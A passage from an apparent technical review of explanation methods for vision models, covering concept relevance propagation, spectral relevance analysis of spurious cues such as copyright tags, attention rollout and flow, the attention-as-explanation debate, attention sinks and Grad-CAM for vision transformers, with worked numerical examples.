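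The detail does seem to matter in some pictures. Englebert and colleagues show a spotted salamander on which only Poly-CAM picks out the spots, and oranges with a smile drawn on them, where Poly-CAM marks the fruit but not the smile. An edge detector would have marked the smile. These are selected examples, but they suggest that a useful control would be to replace the shallow feature maps with the output of a plain edge detector and fuse the maps as before. If the insertion and deletion scores stayed the same, the shallow layers would have added only the photograph's edges.

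Other methods get finer maps without using shallow layers. According to the review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), Augmented Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from each of many transformed copies of an image, then merges the maps into a finer one. The detail comes from how the deep layer responds to each copy. F-CAM trains a decoder to produce a full-resolution map, partly from assumptions about what images look like, so its sharp boundaries may reflect those assumptions rather than anything the classifier computed.

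## Relevance of individual features inside a layer

An explanation map shows where the evidence for a class lies, but not what the network found there. If the map for a photograph of a dog is brightest at the head, the network may have responded to the fur, the ears or the outline. A finer map doesn't settle this, because all three can share the same pixels. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a northern flicker, a woodpecker with a red stripe on its head. The map marks the eye and the stripe, but doesn't show whether their colour or their shape mattered. Maps of other birds almost always mark the head or upper body too.

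LRP already computes part of the missing information. As it propagates backward to the pixels, it assigns relevance to every channel of every layer, and different channels respond to different patterns. The final map sums the channels' contributions at each pixel. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), the method of Achtibat and colleagues, keeps the contributions of different channels separate.

### One channel at a time

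CRP interrupts the backward pass of LRP:

1. Choose a class score y and pass its relevance back to a chosen layer with the usual rules.
2. Set the relevance of every channel in that layer to zero, except for one.
3. Continue the backward pass to the pixels.

With the basic rule, neuron j in the chosen layer sends input i the message

(zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · δⱼ · Rⱼ,

where δⱼ is 1 if the neuron belongs to the selected channel and 0 if it does not. Other LRP rules work in the same way, each with its own fraction in place of zᵢⱼ / zⱼ.

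Suppose a layer has a "fur" channel and an "eye" channel, with one cell each. The fur channel receives 1 from the pixels of a dog's face and 2 from its flank, so its activation is 3. The eye channel receives 3 from the face and 1 from a dark spot in the grass, so its activation is 4. If the "dog" score is the eye activation plus twice the fur activation, it equals 10, and the basic rule gives the fur channel a relevance of 6 and the eye channel a relevance of 4.

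| | Face | Flank | Grass | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map for the fur channel | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Map for the eye channel | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Ordinary LRP map | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |

The two channel maps add up to the ordinary map because, for a given image, LRP multiplies relevance by fixed fractions. The channel maps show that fur contributed more than the eyes did, and that two-fifths of the relevance on the face came from fur. From the ordinary map alone, we might conclude that the network recognised the dog mainly by its face. Similarly, the flicker's head was the most relevant region, but the most relevant single feature was the dotted texture of its body feathers.

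The maps add up in this way only if all the relevance passes through the chosen layer. Inside a block of ResNet-50, some of it bypasses the layer through the residual connection, so the channel maps leave out part of the score.

A layer may have hundreds of channels. One ordinary backward pass gives the relevance of each, so the researcher can make maps for only the highest-ranked few. To explain one spot in the image, CRP can instead rank the channels by the relevance they send to that spot.

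### Finding out what a channel responds to

Researchers usually label a channel based on the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead collect the images in which the channel has the most relevance for a class, a method they call Relevance Maximization. The two sets can differ because a channel may be strongly active in an image while later layers make little use of it for that class.

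Four channels of a VGG-16 network show that channels with similar activations can differ in relevance. All four respond to buttons, and on a picture of a remote control they are active in much the same places. For the class "remote control", two channels whose example images show round buttons have positive relevance, one that responds to keyboard layouts has negative relevance, and the fourth has none. For "laptop", the signs of the first three roughly reverse. The fourth channel is relevant for "typewriter keyboard". Judged by their activations alone, the four channels would have seemed redundant. The z-plus rule would have hidden the evidence against each class, so this kind of analysis needs a signed rule.

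Choosing examples by relevance is better for learning how the network uses a channel for a class, but it shows less of what the channel responds to. If a channel also responds to fences, and no class score depends on that, the examples chosen by relevance will contain no fences. Someone who saw only those examples might be surprised when a fence activates the channel. It therefore makes sense to look at both the examples chosen by relevance and those chosen by activation.

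### From lower features to higher ones

CRP can also apply conditions in several layers at once. If we keep only the fur channel in one layer and only a "short lines" channel in an earlier layer, the map shows the pixels whose relevance passed through both. Adding up the messages between two channels over all their cells measures how much the lower channel contributed to the higher one. If the fur channel has a relevance of 6 and passes 4 to "short lines" and 2 to "brown", then "short lines" contributed two-thirds of the fur channel's relevance in this image.

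Achtibat and colleagues used a photograph of a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird, to trace a channel in VGG-16 that they labelled "animal on branch". The channel's relevance flowed to earlier channels that they labelled horizontal wood, brown knobby shapes, colourful feathers and colourful threads. This plausibly explains how the network combined a bird and a branch, but only for this photograph. They note that other combinations of lower features could activate the same channel. The share of relevance each lower channel receives also depends on the LRP rule, so it doesn't measure what would happen if someone removed that channel.

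### A watermark shared by many classes

CRP has exposed a fault in VGG-16, a widely used network. On an ImageNet photograph of a safe, the map marked a horizontal band across the middle, where the picture has a faint watermark. Achtibat and colleagues identified the channels most relevant in that band. Judging by the images that activated them most, these channels seemed to respond to white strokes, but the images chosen by relevance showed that the network used them mainly to detect writing.

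They then set the 20 most relevant of these channels to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence. The watermark had helped, but the network could still recognise the safe without it. They also looked for the classes in which one of the channels, number 361, was most relevant. They found similar watermarks, which are easy to miss, in photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers.

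The same channel also helps the network recognise a puma by its whiskers and a spider's web by its threads. Deleting it would therefore damage predictions based on good evidence, so Achtibat's team suggest correcting the fault only for the affected classes.

### Grouping the maps of a whole dataset

The search for watermarks began only after somebody noticed one suspicious map. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to search a whole dataset instead. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions, and the name now refers to models that get the right answer from the wrong cue.

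Their best-known case, also about horses, compared a neural network with a Fisher vector model on PASCAL VOC 2007. A Fisher vector model is an older kind of classifier that summarises small local patterns and passes the summary to a linear model. LRP has rules for such models too. The Fisher vector model was much worse overall, with a mean average precision of 60.0% against the network's 72.1%, but it almost matched the network on horses, at 80.5% against 81.6%.

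On some horse photographs, the LRP map for the neural network marked the horse and rider, while the map for the Fisher vector model marked a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted one onto a picture of a Ferrari, its prediction changed from "car" to "horse". The neural network's prediction barely changed when the tag was removed. These edits are stronger evidence than the maps because they directly test whether a model's prediction depends on the tag.

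The researchers found the tag by looking at individual maps. Their method for whole datasets, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), then recovered it as follows:

1. Make an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size, here 20 by 20.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it.
4. Estimate the number of separate groups from the eigenvalues of the resulting network of links, and show the groups to a person.

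Step 4 uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian, which has one eigenvalue of zero for each group with no links to the rest. For example, if four maps form two separate pairs, the eigenvalues of the normalised matrix are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the jump after the second indicates two groups. If a weak link, a tenth as strong as the others, joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.09, 1.91 and 2. The jump stays in the same place, so the method can still find groups that are not perfectly separate.

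For the Fisher vector model, SpRAy sorted the horse pictures into four groups. The maps marked the horse and rider in the first group, and hurdles and other parts of a riding contest in the second. In the other two, they marked the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. Clustering the photographs instead of the maps did not separate the tagged pictures.

The split between upright and wide pictures shows a weakness of SpRAy. It compares maps position by position, so it separates pictures that share a cue if the cue appears in different places. Pictures with a tag that could appear anywhere might not form a group at all. Comparing images by the relevance of their channels, as CRP would allow, could avoid this.

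A second finding is better evidence that SpRAy can reveal unknown faults, since the researchers already knew about the tag. The network needed square inputs, so preprocessing padded the images by copying pixels from their borders. In aeroplane pictures, this often produced plain blue strips. SpRAy found a small group of aeroplane maps that marked the top and bottom edges, a pattern Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand. Filling the strips with random noise instead lowered the average "aeroplane" score more than any other treatment they tried. Plain sky-blue strips tended to raise the score on pictures without aeroplanes.

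### Do people find faults with maps?

Specialists who could edit images and test their suspicions made those discoveries. Showing that maps help other people is harder. Achtibat and colleagues ran a study with online workers, 25 for each type of explanation. They trained two networks, only one of which relied on a thick black border around the picture, then asked the workers whether the border had affected each prediction.

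| | Correctly reported an effect | Correctly reported no effect |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50% in each column. Participants did noticeably better with CRP than with the other methods, although they rated it the least clear. Those who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, but the least accurate. With Grad-CAM, participants said the border had an effect in almost half the cases where it had none.

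But the participants knew to suspect the border, and an engineer who checks a new network usually doesn't know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested that situation. The researchers added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if the figure was below 10% for all the signals and classes.

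They then compared maps by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows results for a hospital tag on X-rays of hands, which the networks had to sort by age group. The "ideal map" marks only the tag.

| | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, compared with the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on tagged images, compared with the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 |
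| Faulty and sound networks compared, images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that maps can confirm a suspicion about a visible tag. The second row weakens that conclusion, because the maps of a sound network, which ignores the tag, resemble the ideal map nearly as much. An engineer relying on the maps could therefore easily reject a sound network.

The third row represents the situation of an engineer whose test images contain no tags. The guided backpropagation maps look much the same for both networks. The gradient maps differ more, and Adebayo and colleagues treat values between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak similarity, so the number alone doesn't prove that the fault is invisible. But the engineer has no sound network to compare with, and no map can mark a tag that isn't in the picture. None of the maps reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the blur was present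 and the researchers knew about it.

Adebayo's team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants saw maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. Others saw the training images that most influenced a prediction, or scores from TCAV, which measures how much the class score depends on a concept the user defines with example images. The table gives the median answers.

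| | Not warned, sound | Not warned, faulty | Warned, sound | Warned, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that no explanation worked for people who had not been warned, and that only TCAV worked for those who had. That is right if "worked" means that people rejected the faulty network. But the maps lowered the faulty network's median rating from 4 to 3 without lowering the sound network's, so they may have raised some doubt. A rating of 3, the middle of the scale, would probably not stop a release.

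These experiments did not include LRP, Grad-CAM or CRP, so they don't refute the findings of Lapuschkin and colleagues. The two sets of results are also compatible. A person who looks at a handful of maps may never see a tag, whereas SpRAy processes every image of a class, including the fifth that have one. But searching the whole dataset cannot help if the maps fail to mark the fault, as happened with the blur.

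Other evidence is mixed. Adebayo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but did little to help them predict its output on new images. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested attribution methods with 1,150 participants in three realistic scenarios and found that the methods' usefulness varied widely between them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests that some explanations may reveal unknown faults, and proposes a common score for comparing different types of explanation on that task. These studies don't support a general claim that maps do or don't help people. CRP's advantage is untested for finding unknown faults, where it would matter most, because Achtibat and colleagues leave that to future work.

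### When a channel is not one feature

CRP is easiest to interpret if each channel stands for one thing, but it's unclear whether channel 361 does. We could say that it detects thin pale lines, or that it detects writing, whiskers and webs. Sometimes several channels share one feature. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that sets of channels generally encode concepts, and CRP can keep a set of channels instead of one. But this doesn't help if the feature is a particular combination, such as one channel minus another.

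Suppose two channels have activations of 3 and 1, and the class score is twice their difference, so y = 4. We can describe the same activations by their sum, 4, and their difference, 2.

| Description | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First channel, second channel | 6, −2 | 4 |
| Sum, difference | 0, 4 | 4 |

In the first description, one feature supports the class and another opposes it, while in the second a single feature supplies the whole score. Both describe the same computation correctly, and both conserve relevance. Individual channels are convenient because the network stores its activations by channel, but this doesn't make them the right units for an explanation.

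A combination of channels is called a direction. TCAV learns a direction from examples by training a linear classifier to separate images that contain a concept from images that don't, then measures how the class score changes along that direction. The concept therefore doesn't need its own channel. However, the user must think of the concept first, so TCAV could expose the hospital tag only when someone tested for it.

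A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions without labels, then rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few of these directions plus an error. Each direction, or sparse feature, is meant to have a clearer meaning than a channel. We can then assign relevance to the features as if they formed an extra layer, but the error must also receive a share. If the autoencoder reproduced the activations of 3 and 1 as 2.7 and 0.9, its features would account for 3.6 of the score, and the remaining 0.4 would belong to the error, which has no interpretation.

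*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) attributes the outputs of language models using sparse features as one of several possible units, and gives the error its own score. The method learns a ranking of the units. At each training step, it keeps a random number of the highest-ranked units, replaces the others with their activations on a contrasting input, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the original output as well as possible. This directly tests whether the chosen units are enough to produce the output, whereas relevance propagation only divides up a score.

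On a benchmark for locating the parts of a language model responsible for a behaviour, the method scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the next best entry. It also beat the gradient methods and the version of LRP that Arora and colleagues tested. Those comparisons used attention heads, whole layers and the connections between them, so they support the scoring approach more than the choice of sparse features. The method also learns one ranking for a whole task and needs pairs of contrasting inputs. It is easy to write two sentences that differ in one name, but for a photograph of a dog, someone would have to decide what the picture should show instead.

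Other recent work aims to score the network's own units with less computation. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) scores all the neurons and attention heads of a language model with one forward and one backward pass, without contrasting inputs. This is fast enough to use on every input, but it doesn't establish whether a single neuron is a meaningful unit. Sparse features don't fully settle that question either, because dictionaries of different sizes can divide the same activations differently, and a person still has to name each feature from examples.

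## Attention weights as explanation maps

The methods described so far compute an explanation map after the network has produced its scores. A vision transformer computes attention weights while producing its scores, and these can be displayed as a map. In the last block of ViT-B/16, each attention head has a row of 197 weights that set how much of each token's value goes into the CLS token, and the class scores depend on that token alone. The map, called raw attention, is made by averaging this row over the 12 heads, dropping the weight from CLS to itself and arranging the other 196 weights in the 14 by 14 grid of patches. It needs no backward pass, but a weight of 0.1 does not necessarily mean that a patch supplied a tenth of the evidence.

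### What the weights leave out

An attention head adds up weighted values, so the weight is only one of two factors in each term. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output for token i as

Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ),

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j, and f(xⱼ) is the value of token j after the linear layer that mixes the heads. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 1 adds a vector of length 0.6, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 6 adds one of length 1.2. Raw attention favours the first token by 3 to 1, although the second adds twice as much.

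This happens systematically in BERT, a transformer for text. BERT's input includes a separator token that marks the end of a passage, and earlier studies had found that this token receives very large attention weights. When Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia extracts through the model, the separator's vectors tended to be short where its weights were large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributed little. They think a head attends to the separator when there is nothing useful to collect. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

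Length is also an incomplete measure, because two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel, or a long vector can point in a direction that doesn't affect the class score.

Raw attention also leaves out the rest of the network. The residual connection carries the CLS token's earlier content past the attention step, so evidence that CLS collected in block 5 may not appear in its attention row in block 12. The two-layer network that follows attention may strengthen one patch's contribution and erase another's. By block 12, the patch tokens contain information from many parts of the image. The weights also don't depend on the class we want to explain, so the raw attention map for a photograph of a dog and a cat is the same for both classes.

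### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two methods that take account of the residual connections and the mixing in earlier blocks. Attention rollout works as follows:

1. Average each block's attention matrix over the heads to get W.
2. Average W with the identity matrix I, which represents the residual connection: A = 0.5W + 0.5I.
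3. Multiply the matrices of all the blocks, with the last block on the left: A_L · … · A₂ · A₁.
4. Take the CLS row of the product as the map.

Suppose a transformer has three tokens and two layers with identical attention. Each triple below gives the weights on CLS, patch 1 and patch 2.

| Token updated | Raw attention | Averaged with the identity | Product of both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.36, 0.405, 0.235 |
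| Patch 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 0, 0.5625, 0.4375 |
| Patch 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

Raw attention gives patch 1 three times the weight of patch 2, but rollout reduces this ratio to about 1.7 to 1. Patch 2 gains because some of its content reaches CLS through patch 1. That route supplies 0.3 · 0.25 = 0.075 of patch 2's total of 0.235. Another 0.1 reaches CLS directly in the second layer, and 0.06 was already in the CLS token after the first layer.

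Without the identity matrix in step 2, the product would give patch 1 a weight of 0.42 and patch 2 a weight of 0.54, which reverses their order. Abnar and Zuidema chose an equal mix because a block adds its input to the output of its attention step, and they rescaled the weights to sum to 1. But in a real network the input and output vectors can differ greatly in length, so the residual connection's true share may be far from one half.

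Attention flow uses the same matrices but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. A patch's score is the largest flow the pipes can carry between the CLS token at the top and that patch at the bottom. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the route. In the example, patch 1 gets 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and patch 2 gets 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.45, so the ratio falls further, to 1.3:1. Computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so doubling the tokens multiplies the time by 16.

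Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer text model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with a blank token, recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer, and compared the ranking of the words with each method's ranking. These are the average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
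|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Raw attention did well in the first layer, where each token still represents its own word, and badly in the later layers. Rollout and flow did better there because they recovered the connection with the input. Their advantage nearly disappeared on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, which was used to classify sentences as positive or negative. In its last layer, the correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

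Rollout still uses only attention weights. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) point out in *LIG* that it ignores the size of the values and the two-layer networks between attention steps. It also gives the same map for every class and cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, before vision transformers were common, researchers argued over whether attention weights explain the decisions of text classifiers at all. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if the weights were faithful explanations, they should have two properties:

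- They should agree with other measures of how much each word matters.
- Different weights should lead to different predictions.

Most of their experiments used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer then averages these vectors, and a final layer makes the prediction.

Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the BiLSTM, the average correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets and classes. For a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention layer, the range was 0.48 to 0.84. They suspect that the BiLSTM causes the difference, because its vector for each word can also contain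 information about the other words.

Jain and Wallace tested the second property by changing the attention weights of trained models. In one example, the model gave a movie review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with high attention on the word "waste". They found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and left the prediction at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They found similar alternatives for many other texts, with some exceptions. When a model recognised diabetes from hospital notes, moving the attention usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

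Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept Jain and Wallace's experiments on agreement but reject those on alternative weights. Jain and Wallace chose new weights for each text separately, whereas a trained model computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, so perhaps no actual model would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that attention may provide one of several explanations, so finding a second doesn't make the first one false.

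"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested models with all the attention weights fixed to be equal. On a set of news articles, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.964 to 0.960. The paper concludes that such tasks are little use for studying attention, because the models don't need it. On the diabetes task, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then successfully trained complete adversarial models to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights. On movie reviews, one such model scored 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with clearly different weights. To test whether the alternative weights were equally informative, they used each set to guide a simple network that processed each word separately. On movie reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700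 with weights from an adversarial model. The original weights therefore contained some information about which words matter, although Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that these weights are not the one true explanation of a prediction.

Kobayashi and colleagues' later point about values helps explain the disagreement. Suppose two words have the same value, 4. The head's output is 4 for any pair of weights that sum to 1, so moving all the attention from one word to the other doesn't change it. The weights don't explain the output here, but the words may still be relevant. Vectors from a BiLSTM can be nearly interchangeable in this way if each one contains the sentiment of the whole review.

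The first property matters more for an explanation map, since a map should show which parts of the input the score depends on. Wiegreffe and Pinter's results support the view that attention contains useful information about importance, but they don't explain why it agrees only weakly with other measures. None of these experiments used a transformer, but a deep transformer also mixes its tokens before the last attention step. In Abnar and Zuidema's experiment, raw attention agreed less with other measures of importance after the first layer, which fits Jain and Wallace's explanation.

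### Maps for a chosen class

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, kept rollout's product of matrices but made each matrix depend on the class. In each block, their method does the following:

1. Use LRP to carry relevance from the chosen class back to every attention weight, which gives a matrix R for each head.
2. Compute ∇A, the gradient of the class score with respect to every attention weight.
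3. Multiply the two matrices entry by entry (⊙), replace negative products with zero and average over the heads.
4. Add the identity matrix for the residual connection: Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺.

As in rollout, the map is the CLS row of the product of these matrices over all the blocks.

Step 1 needs new LRP rules because attention multiplies two sets of activations, the weights and the values. For the product 2 × 3 = 6, gradient times input assigns a relevance of 6 to each factor, which gives a total of 12 instead of 6. Residual connections bring back the basic rule's instability. If two branches contribute 100 and −99 to a sum of 1, they get relevances of 100 and −99.

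Chefer and colleagues rescale each branch's total in proportion to its absolute size. Both factors in the product then get 3, and the two branches of the sum get about 0.503 and 0.497. This conserves relevance and keeps it bounded, but the second branch gets almost half the credit for the sum even though it lowered the sum by 99. AttnLRP, a later method, has its own rules for attention.

They tested the method on ViT-B/16 with the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They masked pixels in order of relevance and measured the area under the accuracy curve between 10% and 90% removal. They also compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines in 4,276 images. All scores are percentages.

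| | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last block | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Gradient and relevance, last block | 18.01 | 52.43 | 59.93 |
| Attention and relevance, all blocks | 18.23 | 52.88 | 59.88 |
| Gradient and relevance, all blocks | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |

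The full method clearly beats rollout on outlines, but by only about one point when the least relevant pixels are removed first, so calling that a large margin is an overstatement. Most of the gain on outlines comes from the new weighting, since the last block alone already beats rollout over all 12 blocks.

The maps also depended on which class was being explained. When Chefer and colleagues explained the correct class instead of the predicted one, their score improved from 17.03 to 16.04 in the test that removes the most relevant pixels first. The score for an ordinary LRP map barely changed, from 41.94 to 41.93.

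### Gradient-weighted attention without LRP

A few months later, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, removed LRP and used the attention weights themselves:

Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺.

The map starts as R = I, so each token is relevant only to itself. Moving from the first block to the last, the method then applies the update

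R ← R + Ā · R.

This equals (I + Ā) · R, so the blocks combine as before, and the only change is that A replaces its LRP relevance. This makes the method easier to implement. Chefer and colleagues also extend it to transformers that link text with images by adding further update rules, and they report that it outperforms earlier methods adapted to such models. An image classifier like ViT-B/16 needs only the rule above.

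The gradient brings back the values that raw attention omits. A head's output for token i is the weighted sum of the values vⱼ. If gᵢ is the gradient of the class score with respect to that output, then

∂y/∂αᵢⱼ = gᵢ · vⱼ.

Multiplying this by αᵢⱼ estimates how much the weighted value adds to the class score, taking account of both its length and its direction. Suppose patch 1 shows a dog and patch 2 a cat:

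| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight from CLS | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Gradient of "dog" | 2 | −1 |
| Gradient of "cat" | −1 | 5 |
| Product for "dog" | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Product for "cat" | −0.6 | 1 |

After the negative products become zero, the "dog" map marks only patch 1 and the "cat" map marks only patch 2, even though CLS attends three times as strongly to the dog as to the cat.

Dropping negative products before averaging over the heads can make a patch with no net effect appear to support the class, as also happens in LayerCAM.

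A more basic objection is that rescaling the class scores can change how these maps rank the patches. Each block's gradient already describes the effect on the final score, but the method multiplies these gradients across blocks. Suppose CLS is linked directly to patch X with a strength of 0.1, and to patch Y only through a third patch, by two links of 0.3. X gets 0.1 and Y gets 0.09. Doubling every class score leaves the order of the classes unchanged but doubles all the gradients. X then gets 0.2 and Y gets 0.36, so Y now ranks first. The map is therefore not an attribution of the score in the sense of LRP or gradient times input, even if it performs well in tests.

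*LeGrad* (2024) avoids the product. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, describe it as a sum, over the layers, of the gradients with respect to the attention maps. In outline, that is

M = ∂y/∂A₁ + ∂y/∂A₂ + … + ∂y/∂A_L,

and the entries for each patch supply its value in the map. Doubling the class scores doubles every term and leaves the map's proportions unchanged. A sum also makes it possible to see how much each layer adds, which *LeGrad* presents as one of the method's advantages. The paper reports good results for outlining objects, for removing parts of the image and for classes that users describe in words.

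However, a gradient alone measures how sensitive the class score is to a change in attention. A patch with an attention weight of 0.001 can get a high value if attending to it more would raise the class score, although it contributed almost nothing to the actual score. The maps can also be unstable. In an example from Wróbel and colleagues, rotating an image by 5 degrees and shifting it by a few pixels changed which features LeGrad marked.

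### Attention sinks and register tokens

Many attention maps of vision transformers contain a few isolated bright patches in places such as empty sky. These patches come from attention sinks, which are tokens that have exceptionally large activations and attract much of the attention from all the other tokens. In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) found about two or three sinks per image in large vision transformers from CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. The sinks formed in the middle layers.

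A sink can hide everything else in a raw attention map. If the sink has a weight of 0.4 and each patch on the dog has 0.02, rescaling the map so that its largest value is 1 leaves each dog patch at 0.05.

Rollout can make this worse because the effect builds up over the blocks. Suppose the sink attends only to itself and every other token gives it a weight of 0.4 in each of six blocks. Rollout averages each attention matrix with the identity matrix, which reduces 0.4 to 0.2. After six blocks, only 0.8⁶, or 26%, of the weight in the CLS row is outside the sink. The other 74% is on a single patch, which may show only sky.

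The large weight doesn't mean that the sky is evidence for the class. If a sink resembles BERT's separator token, its value vector is short and it contributes little. Multiplying by the gradient then helps, because the gradient is small when the value hardly affects the class score. But a sink may also hold information that the network has gathered from the whole image. A gradient-weighted map would then correctly mark the token, but this wouldn't show that the network relied on the sky in that patch.

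The sinks are hard to remove. When Lu and colleagues masked the strongest sink in CLIP, another token took its place, and masking that one produced a third. They found that concentrating attention on a few tokens is critical for forming good features, although the sinks slightly hinder the CLS token in collecting information in later layers. Masking the sinks in those layers made the features cleaner and modestly improved performance on several tasks. But the map then describes a modified network, as it does with the networks rebuilt for CAM.

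Another solution is to add register tokens, which are learned like CLS. A network trained with them can use them instead of patches as sinks, and the map can leave them out because they don't correspond to any patch. According to Lu and colleagues, earlier work found that registers reduce the number of tokens with very large activations but don't remove all the artifacts. Registers also don't help with a network that was trained without them.

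A cleaner map from a network with registers may still be incomplete. If CLS gives the registers 0.6 of its attention, the raw attention map shows only how the remaining 0.4 is divided among the patches. Information from the dog's patches can pass into a register in one block and then into CLS in a later one, without appearing in the last block's weights for those patches. Rollout and Chefer and colleagues' methods can trace that route, as long as the registers stay in the matrices until after the multiplication.

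## Grad-CAM on vision transformers

Grad-CAM needs a set of feature maps, each with one number per position, and the gradient of the class score with respect to every number. A convolutional layer supplies both directly. A vision transformer has several arrays that could serve as the feature maps, so anyone who applies Grad-CAM has to pick one. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) list six candidates in each block and examine how published papers handled the choice.

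### What plays the part of the feature map

The table lists the candidates in the order a ViT-B/16 block computes them. The feed-forward output comes from the two-layer network after attention.

| Candidate | Size | A channel is | Does a row still belong to one patch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First LayerNorm output | 197 × 768 | One feature | As much as it did when it entered the block |
| Attention matrix | 197 × 197 per head | One head | A row shows where one token looks, and the patches are the columns |
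| Head output | 197 × 64 per head | One feature of one head | Weakly, since it mixes values from all tokens |
| Second LayerNorm output | 197 × 768 | One feature | Partly, since it combines the patch's earlier content with the mixture |
| Feed-forward output | 197 × 768 | One feature | Partly, but it holds only the latest change to the token |
| Block output | 197 × 768 | One feature | Partly, with the earlier content included |

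If we drop the CLS row from an array with 768 features, 196 rows remain, and each column forms a 14 by 14 feature map. For the attention matrix, we can instead use the CLS row, which already has one number per patch. We arrange that row as a 14 by 14 map for each head and treat the 12 heads as 12 channels.

Wall and colleagues describe the first LayerNorm output as free of information from other patches, but this is true only in the first block, because tokens entering later blocks have already been through attention. The output of one block and the first LayerNorm output of the next hold the same tokens before and after rescaling, but their maps can differ. An attention sink with very large activations may dominate a map made from the block output, whereas LayerNorm brings all tokens to a similar size.

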